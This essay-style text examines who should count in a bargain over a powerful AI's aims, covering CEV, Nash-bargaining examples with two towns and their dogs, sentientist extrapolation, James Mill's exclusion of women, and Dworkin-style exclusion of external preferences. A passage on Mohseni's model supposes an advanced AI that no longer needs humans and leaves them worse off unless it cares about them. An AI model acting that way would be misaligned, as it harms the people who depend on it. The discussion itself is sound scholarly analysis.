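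Russell agrees with Yudkowsky that protection requires sacrifice. Someone who wants chickens to roam freely and live out their natural lives might have to pay 22 dollars for a dozen eggs. Russell says a person's concern for animals doesn't count as concern if the person gives up nothing for it.

### A vote for every ant

Russell's other reason for not giving each organism a vote is that humans would be hugely outnumbered. Ants alone number an estimated 20 quadrillion, or about 2.4 million for every person. If every ant and every person had an equal seat in a Nash bargain, cared only about itself and valued resources in the same way, all of humanity would get about one part in 2.4 million of the resources.

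Giving more weight to bigger brains doesn't necessarily help. A human brain has roughly a million times as many synapses, or connections between nerve cells, as an ant's. But if weight rises with the logarithm of the number of synapses, a person counts for less than two ants, and all the ants together still outweigh humanity by more than a million to one. Weighting each creature by the resources it needs works better. An ant needs perhaps a ten-millionth of what a person needs, so all the ants together would count for about a quarter as much as humanity. But the main reason to choose this scale is that it gives a tolerable answer, and a different scale would produce a very different world.

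Giving animals seats would also bring their conflicts into the bargain. A gazelle's trustee would want lions to stop hunting, but a lion's trustee couldn't agree unless the lions had something else to eat. A parasitic worm may have no way to live that its host could agree to. For someone who finds this unworkable, the obvious alternative is to let animals count to the extent that people care about them, which is roughly how most societies treat them now.

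These numbers are a strong argument against giving every creature a separate, equal seat. They are a weaker argument against giving a fixed share of the power to one trustee for all ants, or for all animals, because that share would not grow with the number of ants. Somebody would still have to decide how large that share should be.

### Whom one has to coordinate with

The view came up again in 2025 in *Moral Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI alignment. The post discussed Ronen Bar's idea that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, rather than aligned only with human values. Its author had assumed that human-aligned AI would be good for animals because humans care about them, but came to worry that such an AI might ignore farmed animals, shrimp and insects, since many people don't seem to care much about them.

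In the comments, Julian Bradshaw said the one serious problem with CEV is that only humans get to be a source of values. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that this confuses morality with game theory. On Habryka's account, inclusion in CEV depends on whom one has to coordinate with to get the AI built, not on moral status. Humans need one another's cooperation but not that of animals. If people care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will reflect that, and animals will get a share of the future if the people in control want them to have one.

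Habryka also saw no reason to make an irreversible decision about animals now, when people could make it later with the help of far more intelligence. Bradshaw thought that might be too late, because other beings could become sources of values in their own right only if humanity's extrapolated wishes allowed it, and people worried about factory farming have no guarantee of that. Another commenter compared leaving out animals to including only Americans and hoping they would turn out to care about foreigners.

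A practical argument for drawing the line at humans is that proposals to include others could multiply. One participant imagined vegans asking to add animals, Mormons asking for God, others asking for trees, future people or their dead ancestors, and everyone refusing to join until they got their way. With no agreement, the powerful would do as they liked. "Every living human, equally" is an obvious place to stop. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out.

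The need for coordination explains very well why dogs get no say over an AI's values, but it doesn't explain why babies do, since nobody needs a baby's cooperation to build an AI either. Two of Arbital's reasons for including babies, their presence in the future and their relatives' feelings, also apply to some dogs and their owners. The case for treating babies differently from dogs therefore rests mostly on the simplicity of a rule that includes all humans and no animals, and partly on a feeling that ignoring powerless people is worse than ignoring powerless animals. That widely shared feeling is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from game theory.

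### The same view in moral philosophy

This position already appears in contract theories of morality that don't involve AI. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier derives morality from the terms that rational people would accept because each gains from cooperating. His bargaining rule matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the two-person case. Animals, the unborn and some severely disabled people have nothing to offer in such a bargain, and Gauthier accepts that they fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

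But Gauthier was wary of letting affection into the bargain. Gauthier's theory is about what people would agree to if they took no interest in one another's interests, partly because caring about one another can lead people to accept arrangements that exploit them. Gauthier was concerned with affection for the other parties, not for dogs. Still, Hill would also benefit from keeping its love of dogs out of the talks, because it loses land to Shore by bringing it in. So one can agree with Gauthier about who belongs in the bargain and still doubt that care should help set its terms.

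Peter Carruthers (1992), in *The Animals Issue*, gives people's feelings a larger role. Carruthers holds that moral rules are those that rational agents could agree on, and that animals have no direct claim under them because they are not rational agents. On this view, animals get indirect protection because many people love them and others should respect those feelings, much as they should respect people's attachment to a fine old building.

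Carruthers saw that this does not protect an animal whose suffering nobody will ever learn about. In one of the book's examples, a woman named Astrid leaves Earth for good in a spaceship and, out of boredom, throws darts at her cat. Nobody back home can be upset by it. Carruthers says that Astrid still acts wrongly, because she shows a kind of cruel character that matters in how people treat one another. Carruthers gives infants full moral standing, arguing that there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, and that trying to draw one would be dangerous and threaten social stability.

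A Nash bargain reflects people's affection for animals through their utilities, but it reflects a judgement about Astrid's character only if some bargainer cares what sort of person she is. A bargain over an AI's aims would therefore protect animals less reliably than Carruthers's theory does, unless the bargainers wanted the AI to prevent cruelty that nobody would see.

### What wealth can and cannot settle

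Those who think bargainers' care is protection enough can point out that a powerful AI might make everyone very rich. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell describes a future in which machines do every stage of production and material goods become almost as cheap to copy as a digital newspaper. Arguing over who has more would then be pointless. Such wealth would help the dogs if, as seems likely, extra land matters less to a town that already has plenty.

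But Russell adds that people also fight for other reasons, such as religion, and wealth doesn't remove those. Many wishes concern the world at large, whoever owns it. Suppose Hill wants the AI to feed and protect wild animals so that none of them starve or get eaten, while Shore wants wilderness left alone everywhere because it values untouched nature, not because it is cruel or greedy. Dividing the land satisfies neither, because Hill would still care about the animals on Shore's half and Shore would still object to the interference on Hill's.

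If the two towns have equal power and equal gains, and Hill values the intervention exactly as much as Shore dislikes it, their terms in the effective-weight formula cancel. The wild animals' welfare then has no net effect on the outcome, although Hill cares about it a great deal. Ten times as much land would not change that, and if the towns turned the extra land into wilderness, there would be more animals to disagree about. Wealth makes care for others easier to act on mainly when that care competes with other people's consumption, and it may not help at all when the care competes with their ideals.

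### A few powerful bargainers

The argument about a caring minority also assumes that the minority takes part in the bargain. On LessWrong, a participant who had some sympathy with Habryka's approach objected that a real bargain would give far too much weight to powerful people, such as heads of state and employees of AI companies. The participant knew of no bargain that had given equal weight to everyone in the world, and thought a negotiation among a few powerful people far more likely.

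Habryka answered that people would have to be able to check the AI's instructions, which favours simple principles, and that a very unequal plan might set off a race in which everyone loses. Habryka would back equal weights largely to avoid such a race, because almost any reasonable division is far better than a fight over world domination. This gives the powerful a good reason to prefer an equal division to a disastrous race, but it is a weaker reason to expect an equal division, since a handful of governments and companies could also avoid a race by agreeing among themselves.

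A bargain among only a few people can easily leave out the minority who care about those with no say. Suppose 5 percent of people care strongly about animals. If 100 bargainers were picked at random, the chance that none of them cared would be about 0.6 percent. With ten bargainers, it would be about 60 percent. Real negotiators are not a random sample, and some would answer to voters or members who do care. But if none of the ten answers to such people or cares about animals personally, the animals' effective weight is zero, however many people outside the bargain would have spoken up for them.

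## The view that protection should not depend on charity

If a handful of bargainers can leave animals with no weight just by not caring about them, one remedy is to stop making their protection depend on who cares. Adrià Moret (2023) argues for this remedy at length in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. Moret objects to CEV's humans-only extrapolation base and proposes one that includes every being that can feel.

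### An AI built on one executive's wishes

Moret asks readers to imagine two narrower versions of CEV, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds the AI and one that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Either might turn out well, because after long reflection the chief executive might come to care about everyone equally, and men might come to care equally about women. But Moret thinks nobody would accept either version if one covering all humans were available, because there is a real chance that this care would not develop, and then nothing else would protect the people left out. Animals would face the same risk if the AI extrapolated only humans' wishes, since their protection would depend on humans coming to care about them.

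Even bargainers who do care about those with no say may give them little. Suppose Hill alone controls the AI and cares about Shore's welfare half as much as its own. Each town benefits less and less from additional land (x units are again worth 2√x). Hill would keep 0.8 of the land and give Shore 0.2. If Shore had an equal seat in a Nash bargain, it would get at least half.

Moret also thinks the promise to animals is less credible than the promise to women would be. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and they have treated animals badly. Moret imagines a world in which men had treated women as people now treat factory-farmed animals, making them suffer throughout short lives and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. That history would be more reason to fear a men-only AI, and factory farming is likewise a reason to fear a humans-only one.

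Someone who shares Habryka's view can reject both narrower versions for a different reason, which is that the people left out would fight. Women and rival companies can refuse to cooperate, but pigs can't, so the comparison would have no bearing on pigs. But suppose the chief executive had built the AI in secret and nobody could stop it. Leaving people out would no longer be risky, yet most people would still feel wronged, so the danger of conflict can't be all that is wrong with leaving them out. This doesn't prove that pigs are wronged in the same way, but it makes the dispute one about moral status, which the appeal to coordination was meant to avoid.

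Moret also argues that keeping animals out of the base matters only if including them would change what the AI does. In that case, human care does not already give animals the protection that inclusion would.

### Including every being that might feel

Moret calls the alternative Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. It works like CEV but starts from the wishes of all sentient beings. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, give the model more knowledge and time, and act on the wishes that the resulting models had in common. Only the model would change, so a real squirrel would stay as it was. Moret sees no difference in principle between squirrels and people here, since people can't work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either.

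It is hard to say, though, what would be left of a squirrel's outlook after so much improvement. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about six-month-olds. Moret falls back on the claim that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. That would be enough to protect a squirrel from a great deal, but a trustee could argue for the same protection without any extrapolation.

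The test for inclusion is whether a being has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Yudkowsky treats the possibility of being wrong about animals as a reason to leave them out for now. Moret treats it as a reason to include them, because an act that might harm somebody is worse, other things equal, than one that can't. The test is only a threshold, and Moret gives no formula for how much each being counts once it is included. That matters a great deal when numbers are large. If ants have a 1 percent chance of being sentient, counting each in proportion to that chance would cut their advantage over people from 2.4 million to one to about 24,000 to one.

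Moret relies instead on the strength of wishes. A predator's extrapolated wishes might favour hunting, but the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, so the prey's wishes should prevail. This is a good answer where one side stands to suffer terribly, but it doesn't settle milder conflicts, such as how to divide land between a town and a billion mildly contented ants.

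Future beings join the base when they begin to exist, so at each moment the AI acts on the wishes of everyone then alive. Moret rejects the more obvious rule of satisfying whoever will exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create huge numbers of minds that are very easy to please and serve them instead. Under Moret's rule, those already alive decide who comes into existence, knowing that the newcomers will then have a say.

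But this leaves future people dependent on charity until they are born. Hill's great-grandchildren would join the base at birth, and by then earlier generations might have used up the land. Moret's proposal therefore does much more for animals alive today than for distant generations.

Moret also concedes that other considerations could outweigh the reasons for the proposal. An AI built to value many kinds of mind might create a great many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. If an error reversed the AI's goal, a better intended goal would lead to a worse result. And if other decision-makers strongly preferred a humans-only base, pushing for a wider one could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build such an AI, but thinks knowing how much better it would be helps in judging compromises. The worry about backlash resembles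 Yudkowsky's worry about a fight over who rules the world, so the two disagree more about what would be ideal than about what to do.

Others have since made related complaints about present-day AI. Tse and colleagues (2025) argue that the main methods for aligning AI systems take no account of animals, according to *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026). *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for explicitly weighing human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, and suggests that alignment may eventually need an ethical framework covering many species.

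### The powerless people already in the base

CEV's own list of members gives Moret's side another argument, because it includes people who cannot help or hinder an AI project. Arbital lists young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and any retrievable cryonics patients, meaning people frozen after death whom future medicine could revive.

A comment on the Arbital page suggests that the natural way to prevent conflict is to give each individual enough influence to have no reason to defect. A base designed only for that purpose would give researchers, investors and regulators a lot of influence and infants none. Counting every living human equally takes influence away from many of the people best able to cause trouble. The need for cooperation is therefore a poor explanation for both the equal weights and the inclusion of babies.

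Arbital's four reasons for including the powerless apply unevenly even among humans:

| Reason for inclusion | Orphaned infant | Uncontacted tribe | Family dog | Farmed pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will be present in the future | Yes | Yes | For some years | For some months |
| Its relatives might take offence | No | No, they haven't heard of AI either | Its owners might | No |
| Ignoring it seems unkind | Yes | Yes | To many people | To some people |
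| Including it keeps the boundary simple | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Yudkowsky's main argument for including only living humans is that the boundary is simple. Moret replies that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating a single person would be even simpler. That is true, but Yudkowsky wants a boundary that strangers can agree on without further argument. There are few hard cases about who is a living human, whereas people could easily disagree about whether animals such as shrimp and beetles have a "non-negligible chance" of sentience.

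This is a good practical reason for drawing the line around humans, though the frozen patients show that even this line took some judgement. But it does little to show that nothing is owed to those outside. The bargainers could keep a humans-only base and still agree on some fixed protection for animals. They would need to settle on a standard of treatment, but not on how many votes an animal should have.

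Moret also points out that what people consider unkind changes over time. People today would find it outrageous to leave out powerless humans, but people in many earlier periods would not have. An AI built on what they found acceptable would have left out a large part of humanity.

### James Mill and the interests of women

In an 1820 essay on government, the philosopher and reformer James Mill applied this kind of reasoning to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* explains that he thought people with unchecked power always abuse it, and that only frequent elections make rulers serve the public. He rejected "virtual representation", the idea that members elected by a few can speak for the many. Yet he publicly proposed giving the vote only to male heads of household over forty.

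James Mill's justification was that people could be "struck off without inconvenience" if their interests were indisputably included in someone else's. He thought this was true of children, because of their parents, and of almost all women, because of their fathers or husbands. His son John Stuart Mill later called this the worst paragraph his father ever wrote. He also recalled growing up "in the absence of love and in the presence of fear", which suggests that James Mill's interests did not safely include those of his own child.

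The Irish writers William Thompson and Anna Wheeler answered Mill in *Appeal of one half of the human race* (1825). Only Thompson's name is on the title page, but his opening letter credits Wheeler with the ideas and with writing some of the pages. *‘Political…Civil and Domestic Slavery’*, a study of Wheeler and the philosopher Harriet Taylor Mill, treats Wheeler as a co-author.

Thompson and Wheeler argued from Mill's own premise that women needed protection too. They estimated that about half of humanity was under 21 and half of the adults were women, so Mill was trusting a quarter of the human race with power over the rest. If men could be trusted with power over women and children, there was no reason to fear their power over other men, and Mill had no case for elections. If they couldn't, women needed protection at least as much as men did. Thompson and Wheeler thought women needed it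 more, because people are more tempted to abuse power over those who are less able to resist.

They also attacked the step from "almost all" women to all of them. Widows and grown women without living fathers had nobody whose interests could include theirs, but Mill's rule excluded them too. Mill would surely object to the same reasoning if, in their example, he met a dozen smugglers on a walk and a judge ordered all thirteen men transported to a penal colony because almost all of them were guilty.

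The argument did not fit women who did have fathers either. Grown sons shared their fathers' work and amusements far more than daughters did, yet Mill allowed that a grown son's interests were his own. Thompson and Wheeler granted that a daughter, like her father's servants and animals, may be treated better when he prospers, but remarked that this would be true even if her position were as lowly as a cat's.

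Defenders of bargainers' care do not have to repeat Mill's mistake of treating some people's interests as wholly included in others', because Yudkowsky's argument requires only that enough people care strongly enough. And as Pollak observed, affection probably did help many nineteenth-century wives. But the warning that abuse is most likely where the weaker party can do least about it still applies, and it gives us a reason to expect less from bargainers' care for pigs than from their care for one another.

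The case for giving women the vote is harder to apply to animals. Women could say what they wanted, as Wheeler did, and could use a vote to get it. Thompson and Wheeler would have denied children the vote, because a child can't use it for anybody's benefit. But they called the supposed identity of interest between parent and child a fiction, and asked why the law had to protect children from their parents if it were real. They thus supported legal protection for those who cannot share in power, and a dog or an infant needs much the same.

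### What is wrong with relying on care

People who object to relying on charity may mean that care can stop, that it follows the carer's idea of what is good for those it protects, or that it gives them no claim of their own. These objections have different answers.

Thompson and Wheeler argued that even a wife whose pleasures equalled her husband's would be worse off than he was, because she couldn't count on them to last. In the original version of the towns' bargain, if Hill's care fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the dogs' share would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, and if Hill stopped caring, the dogs would get nothing. If the dogs also had a trustee with as much power as each town, their share would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 if Hill stopped caring.

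The best reply is that a bargain over an AI's aims could lock in Hill's care for the dogs. If the towns can't reopen the deal, Hill's later indifference won't matter, and the dogs will be safer than pets are now. A trustee's seat is no more permanent than such a deal, because whoever grants the seat may be able to take it away. This reply is convincing if the deal really is final, but it fails if the AI keeps adjusting its aims to people's current wishes. Even under a final deal, the dogs' protection depends on how much Hill happens to care when it signs.

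The complaint about the carer's idea of what is good is harder to answer. Thompson and Wheeler described fathers who let their daughters decide little beyond the colour and fashion of their clothes. These fathers kept their daughters out of business and politics, which left the daughters unprepared for either. Wheeler argued that the faults people considered natural in women came from subjection and that equality would cure them. A carer with enough power can thus change those in their care to fit the carer's idea of what is good. People have done this to dogs by breeding them for flat faces, which people find appealing but which often make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

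One reply is that anyone who speaks for a dog needs some idea of what is good for dogs, and a trustee's idea may be wrong too. Extrapolation would also correct owners' factual mistakes. But the owner who refuses to let his dog go to the farm already knows it would be happier there. He wants it at home, and more knowledge may not change that. A trustee chosen for having no stake in where the dog lives could still misjudge what it needs, but wouldn't have that reason to keep it at home.

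Even reliable and well-informed care may leave those it protects without a claim. If Shore agrees with Hill to protect the dogs and then harms them, it breaks its promise to Hill. Hill can forgive Shore, or give up the dogs' protection in exchange for a better harbour, and the dogs have no standing to object. Thompson and Wheeler thought that being unable to direct their own lives would make wives less happy than their husbands, even if both enjoyed the same pleasures.

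A defender of care can answer that dependence on goodwill matters to a woman who knows that she depends on her husband's, but not to a dog, which has no idea of its standing and wants food, company and freedom from pain. This seems right about dogs' dignity, but it is less convincing about infants, who will later understand how others treated them. It also doesn't deal with the harbour case, because a dog that doesn't care about its rights still suffers if Hill trades away its protection. A claim that Hill could not waive would prevent that trade, even if the dog didn't understand it.

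### When humans have no leverage

Humans could end up depending on care in the same way. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that people and advanced AI will keep benefiting each other because each needs the other. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and for humans that may be worse than life before AI. Both sides could then prefer an agreement to a fight, even if the agreement left people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

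In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide 1 unit of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will still give them resources in exchange for what they supply, up to the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Suppose people need 0.1 units to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI can produce 70 percent of its output alone, it would give up as much as 0.3 to keep their cooperation, so trade could cover this need. If it can produce 95 percent alone, it would give up at most 0.05, which isn't enough. People have some further leverage if they can harm the AI, but this shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage they can do.

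Once people have no leverage of either kind, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures its care by a number α between 0 and 1, which is the weight it puts on human welfare, with the rest on its own goal. An AI that no longer needs people must have at least

α = κx / (κx + b)

where κ is its output per unit of resources, x is the share people need, and b is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x at 0.1, the minimum is about 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000.

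Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units chosen and that only the trend is meaningful. The trend also assumes that the AI's demand for resources has no limit. If technology reduces what people need as fast as the AI's abilities grow, the care required may stay well below 1.

One objection is that very unequal partners often stay together, as people and farm animals have. Mohseni answers that in such cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

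The dependence can arise even if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. In that case, Mohseni says, the other party is whoever controls the AI, and α is how much those people care about everyone else. Most of humanity would then be in the position of Hill's dogs. A group that controlled the supply of computer chips would have leverage, but everyone else would still depend on how that group treated them.

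Mohseni argues that a law can protect people who have lost all leverage only if someone enforces it, so their protection still depends on whether the enforcer cares about them. A trustee for Hill's dogs would face the same difficulty, because the dogs could do nothing if the towns stopped honouring the seat.

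## The view that each voiceless party should be counted exactly once

Even if the towns always honour the trustee's seat, a difficulty remains if Hill still cares about its dogs, because Hill and the trustee then both bargain for them. People who hold that each being should count exactly once regard this as double counting. They think the bargain should ignore other people's care for the dogs once the dogs have a trustee.

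### The dogs with a trustee

In the original example, Hill and Shore divide 1 unit of land, and Hill's care alone gets the dogs 0.25. A variant adds a trustee with as much power as each town. The trustee's utility is the dogs' welfare, 2√z, or 0 if the talks fail.

Suppose first that the bargain ignores Hill's care. Hill's utility is then just its own land, x, and Shore's is its own land, y. The three maximize

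x × y × 2√z

The logarithm of this is log x + log y + ½ log z, plus a constant. Dividing a fixed amount of land to maximize a sum like this gives each party a share proportional to the number in front of its logarithm. Those numbers are 1, 1 and ½, so Hill and Shore each get 0.4 of the land and the dogs get 0.2. The dogs get half as much as a town because their welfare grows only with the square root of their land.

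If the bargain counts Hill's care as well, Hill's utility is x + √z, and the three maximize

(x + √z) × y × 2√z

If Hill keeps no land, its utility is √z, which is half the trustee's. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units in which a party measures its utility, so Hill bargains like a second trustee for the dogs. The product becomes 2yz, which is largest when Shore and the dogs have 0.5 each.

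The product is highest when Hill keeps no land. A little more land for Shore would raise the logarithm of the product at the rate 1/0.5, or 2. Land for the dogs would also raise it at the rate 2, of which 1 comes from the trustee's utility and 1 from Hill's. Land for Hill would raise it at the rate of only 1/√0.5, or about 1.41, so moving land to Hill would lower the product. If Hill's share could be negative, the product would keep rising until that share reached about −0.27 units. Since it can't be negative, Hill's share stops at zero.

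Hill doesn't have to care very strongly for this to happen. When the dogs have a trustee in the bargain, any level of care above about 0.35 leaves Hill with no land. Without a trustee, the threshold is about 0.58.

| Bargain over 1 unit | Hill's land | Shore's land | Dogs' land | Hill's utility, including its care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's care alone | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Trustee, ignoring Hill's care | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
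| Trustee and Hill's care | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

### Who pays for counting twice

When the dogs have a trustee, also counting Hill's care gives them another 0.3 units and Shore another 0.1. Both gains come out of Hill's share. If each town's benefit from its own land flattens the way the dogs' does, ignoring Hill's care gives each party a third. Counting it raises the dogs' share to 0.48 and lowers Hill's to 0.18, while Shore still gets a third.

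Hill loves its dogs, but its utility, including its pleasure in them, falls from 0.85 to 0.71 when the bargain counts its care for them. Hill would like the dogs to have a little more than 0.2 of the land, but not half of it. Shore complained earlier that a trustee would be like a second negotiator for Hill. Here Hill has the stronger complaint, because its own negotiator ends up working entirely for the dogs.

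Ignoring Hill's care also leaves the dogs with less land, 0.2 instead of the 0.25 that care alone secured. The trustee would need a third more power than each town to make up the difference. This result depends on how much land there is. With a trustee and no care, the dogs always get a fifth of the total, whereas care alone gives them a fixed 0.25 once Hill has land to spare. They therefore get more with the trustee whenever there are more than 1.25 units, and with 10 units they get 2 instead of 0.25.

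Hill could also make up the difference itself. When the dogs have 0.2, Hill would still rather give them a little more land than keep it, so it would give them another 0.05 after the deal. The dogs would then have 0.25, the same as with care alone, but Hill would have 0.35 instead of 0.125 and Shore would have 0.4 instead of 0.625. So if Hill can make gifts afterwards, replacing its care with a trustee shifts most of the burden of protecting the dogs from Hill to Shore. But if the AI's aims are final and leave no room for gifts, the dogs stay at 0.2, even though a gift would have made both them and Hill better off without taking anything from Shore.

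### Dworkin and Harsanyi on what should count

The best-known philosophical argument for leaving care out comes from Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) examines it in detail. Dworkin separates personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about who else should have them. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude Black students because this improves his own chances of admission has a personal preference. If he wants it because he despises them, his preference is external. External preferences can also come from kindness, as when someone wishes Black students well but wants white students to succeed because he feels more warmly toward them.

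Dworkin thought that adding up people's preferences appeals to us because it treats everyone's wishes equally. But if the total includes external preferences, how well a person does depends partly on how much others like them, so people's wishes are no longer treated equally.

The same thing can happen to animals. Suppose Hill's dogs and a herd of pigs each have a trustee with as much power as a town, and land benefits both equally. Nobody cares about the pigs. If the bargain ignores Hill's care for its dogs, the dogs and the pigs each get a sixth of the land. If it counts Hill's care, the dogs get two fifths and the pigs get one fifth. The pigs gain slightly because Hill again ends up with no land, but the dogs now get twice as much as the pigs only because Hill is fond of dogs.

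Dworkin was criticizing a method that claims to be impartial. The owners of an AI may bargain simply because each of them gains, without promising to treat everyone equally, so his argument gives them no reason to ignore anybody's care. But people who want a trustee for the dogs usually want one because they think the dogs' welfare should matter regardless of who loves them. It would be odd for them to insist that the dogs also get extra weight for being loved.

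The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded much less, leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of his measure of social welfare but keeping people's special concern for family and friends. He reasoned that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. By 1988 he had accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion, which also covers kindness. Malice is more objectionable than kindness, and one can exclude it without accepting the argument about double counting. But both make one being's prospects depend on another's feelings.

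Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a numerical example of how counting people's concern for others can go wrong. One person is selfish. The other is kind, and her utility is her own welfare plus half of his. The first policy gives him a welfare of 2 and her a welfare of 7, for a total of 9. The second gives him 6 and her 2, for a total of 8. If we add their utilities instead, the first policy scores 2 + 8 = 10 and the second scores 6 + 5 = 11. The second now scores higher because the selfish person's welfare counts one and a half times. But the kind person prefers the first policy, by 8 to 5, so adding her concern to the total favors the policy she would vote against.

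Ng applies the argument to children. Most parents care enough about their children for society to leave family decisions to them, and the law steps in when parents are badly neglectful. Ng argues that the law should then make a child's welfare count as much as a parent's, but that making it count for more would overcorrect.

### When private values are enough

Economists reached a similar conclusion while working out how to value public projects. In a 1993 paper, *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, Paul Milgrom argued that a project's benefits are the sum of what it is worth to each person privately, excluding what people would pay for one another's sake. According to Bergstrom, several environmental economists found this hard to accept when Milgrom presented the paper at a conference.

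Bergstrom's example of a couple, Alice and Bob, shows why Milgrom's rule often works. Each values their own extra room at 100 dollars a month and the other's extra room at 50. Bergstrom advises asking each of them only what their own room is worth to them. The answers add up to 200 dollars, and the larger apartment can make both better off only if the extra rent is less than that.

The rule works because a pure altruist cares as much about other people's losses as about their gains. Suppose Alice and Bob each pay exactly what their own room is worth to them. Bob is then no better or worse off than before, so Alice has no reason to be pleased or sorry for him. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) proves that, for any number of people and projects of any size, a pure altruist who knows that everyone else pays their full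 private value will pay only her own private value, as an egoist would. If the project costs less than the sum of these values, everyone can pay a little less than their own value and be better off.

So a project that passes the private test can always benefit everyone, provided people share the cost suitably. But some projects that fail the test could also benefit everyone. If Alice is poor and Bob is rich and fond of her, he may welcome a project that costs him more than his private benefit from it, because it helps her. But Bob would also be glad to give Alice money without any project. Bergstrom therefore considers cases in which people have already made every such transfer that would please everyone.

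Even in those cases, a project can fail the private test as a whole and still be able to benefit everyone. But private values do show the right direction of change, given some standard assumptions about preferences and costs. If a little more of something is worth less to people privately than it costs, no increase of any size can benefit everyone. Suppose a town is considering a larger park, and the first bit of extra land is worth less to people privately than it costs. Shrinking the park slightly and sharing the savings could then benefit everyone. If enlarging the park could also benefit everyone, the town could choose an average of the two plans that kept the park at its present size. Everyone would still benefit, though only the division of money would change. But people have already made all the transfers that could benefit everyone, so the larger park can't do so.

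An exception arises when people care about only one part of another person's life. The economist Michael Jones-Lee studied people who care about others' safety but not about their wealth in the same way. Such a person is glad when a new crash barrier protects her neighbour and less troubled by the tax he pays for it. The right value for the barrier then lies between the sum of private values and the sum that includes altruism.

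Suppose, in the apartment example, that Alice and Bob enjoy each other's rooms as much as before but care only half as much about each other's rent. If they split the rent, the apartment is now worth taking at up to 240 dollars instead of 200. If they don't care about each other's rent at all, the limit is 300, and it is correct to count all of their care. Because the answer varies in this way, *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson, 1992) derives separate rules for different kinds of altruism.

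Bergstrom's result supports ignoring Hill's care only if the dogs have a trustee. Alice can leave Bob's lounge out of her answer because Bob includes it in his. If nobody answers for the dogs, a sum of private values leaves them out. The result is also about which changes could benefit everyone, while a Nash bargain decides how to divide the gains. It therefore can't show that 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are the right shares. Those shares don't meet Bergstrom's starting condition until Hill has given the dogs 0.05.

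Much of people's concern for animals may also be closer to Jones-Lee's exception than to pure altruism. For example, an owner may want their dog to stay at home, but the dog's trustee won't ask for that just because the owner wants it. Counting the owner's wish therefore wouldn't be double counting, though there may be other good reasons to ignore it.

### Does ignoring care silence the kindest?

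The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences fails to treat people equally. As Chang reports, Hart called it "undercounting", and the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker wrote of "half counting". If Shore wants a golf course and Hill wants its dogs to run free, a bargain that leaves out external preferences counts everything Shore wants but only part of what Hill wants.

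Chang agrees that calling external preferences "double counting" is not an argument against including them, because they look like a second count only to someone who has already decided to leave them out. Dworkin later wrote that he meant the phrase only to summarize his argument. The argument itself has to be that partial feelings conflict with the purpose of treating everyone equally, which is why Chang sides with Dworkin.

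The economist Michael Hanemann objected to Milgrom on much the same grounds as Hart did to Dworkin. Hanemann thought that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other and that people should decide for themselves what they value. He pointed out that when Catholics ate fish out of duty, no economist proposed leaving them out of estimates of the demand for fish.

A thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi and the serial killer Ted Bundy illustrates the objection. In it, Bundy cares only about himself. A bargain that counts only what people want for themselves would count all of Bundy's wishes but ignore the ones for which we most admire Gandhi, which seems to penalize Gandhi for his kindness.

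But adding up only selfish utilities gives Gandhi exactly what he wants. Let G be how well Gandhi does for himself and B be how well Bundy does. Gandhi cares about both equally, so his full utility is G + B, while Bundy's is just B. If an AI adds up only their selfish utilities, it maximizes G + B, which is Gandhi's full utility. If it adds up their full utilities, it maximizes G + 2B and counts Bundy's interests twice.

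Suppose Gandhi and Bundy have 10 units of food to share, and each gets a selfish utility of 2√x from x units. Maximizing the sum of their selfish utilities gives them 5 units each. Maximizing the sum of their full utilities gives Gandhi 2 and Bundy 8, and Gandhi's full utility drops from 8.9 to 8.5. A Nash bargain in which both would otherwise get nothing also gives them 5 units each if it counts only selfish utilities, but it gives Gandhi about 1.5 and Bundy about 8.5 if it counts full utilities. Likewise, when Hill's dogs had a trustee, Hill did better by its own standards if the bargain ignored its care.

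Ignoring external preferences answers the objection when altruists want for others what those others want for themselves, and those others already have a say. But Gandhi might want Bundy to find spiritual salvation, which Bundy doesn't want. Ignoring Gandhi's external preferences would then leave that wish uncounted, because nothing in Bundy's utility corresponds to it. Or Gandhi might want people to stop killing cows. If no trustee represents the cows, ignoring his concern for them leaves their interests uncounted too.

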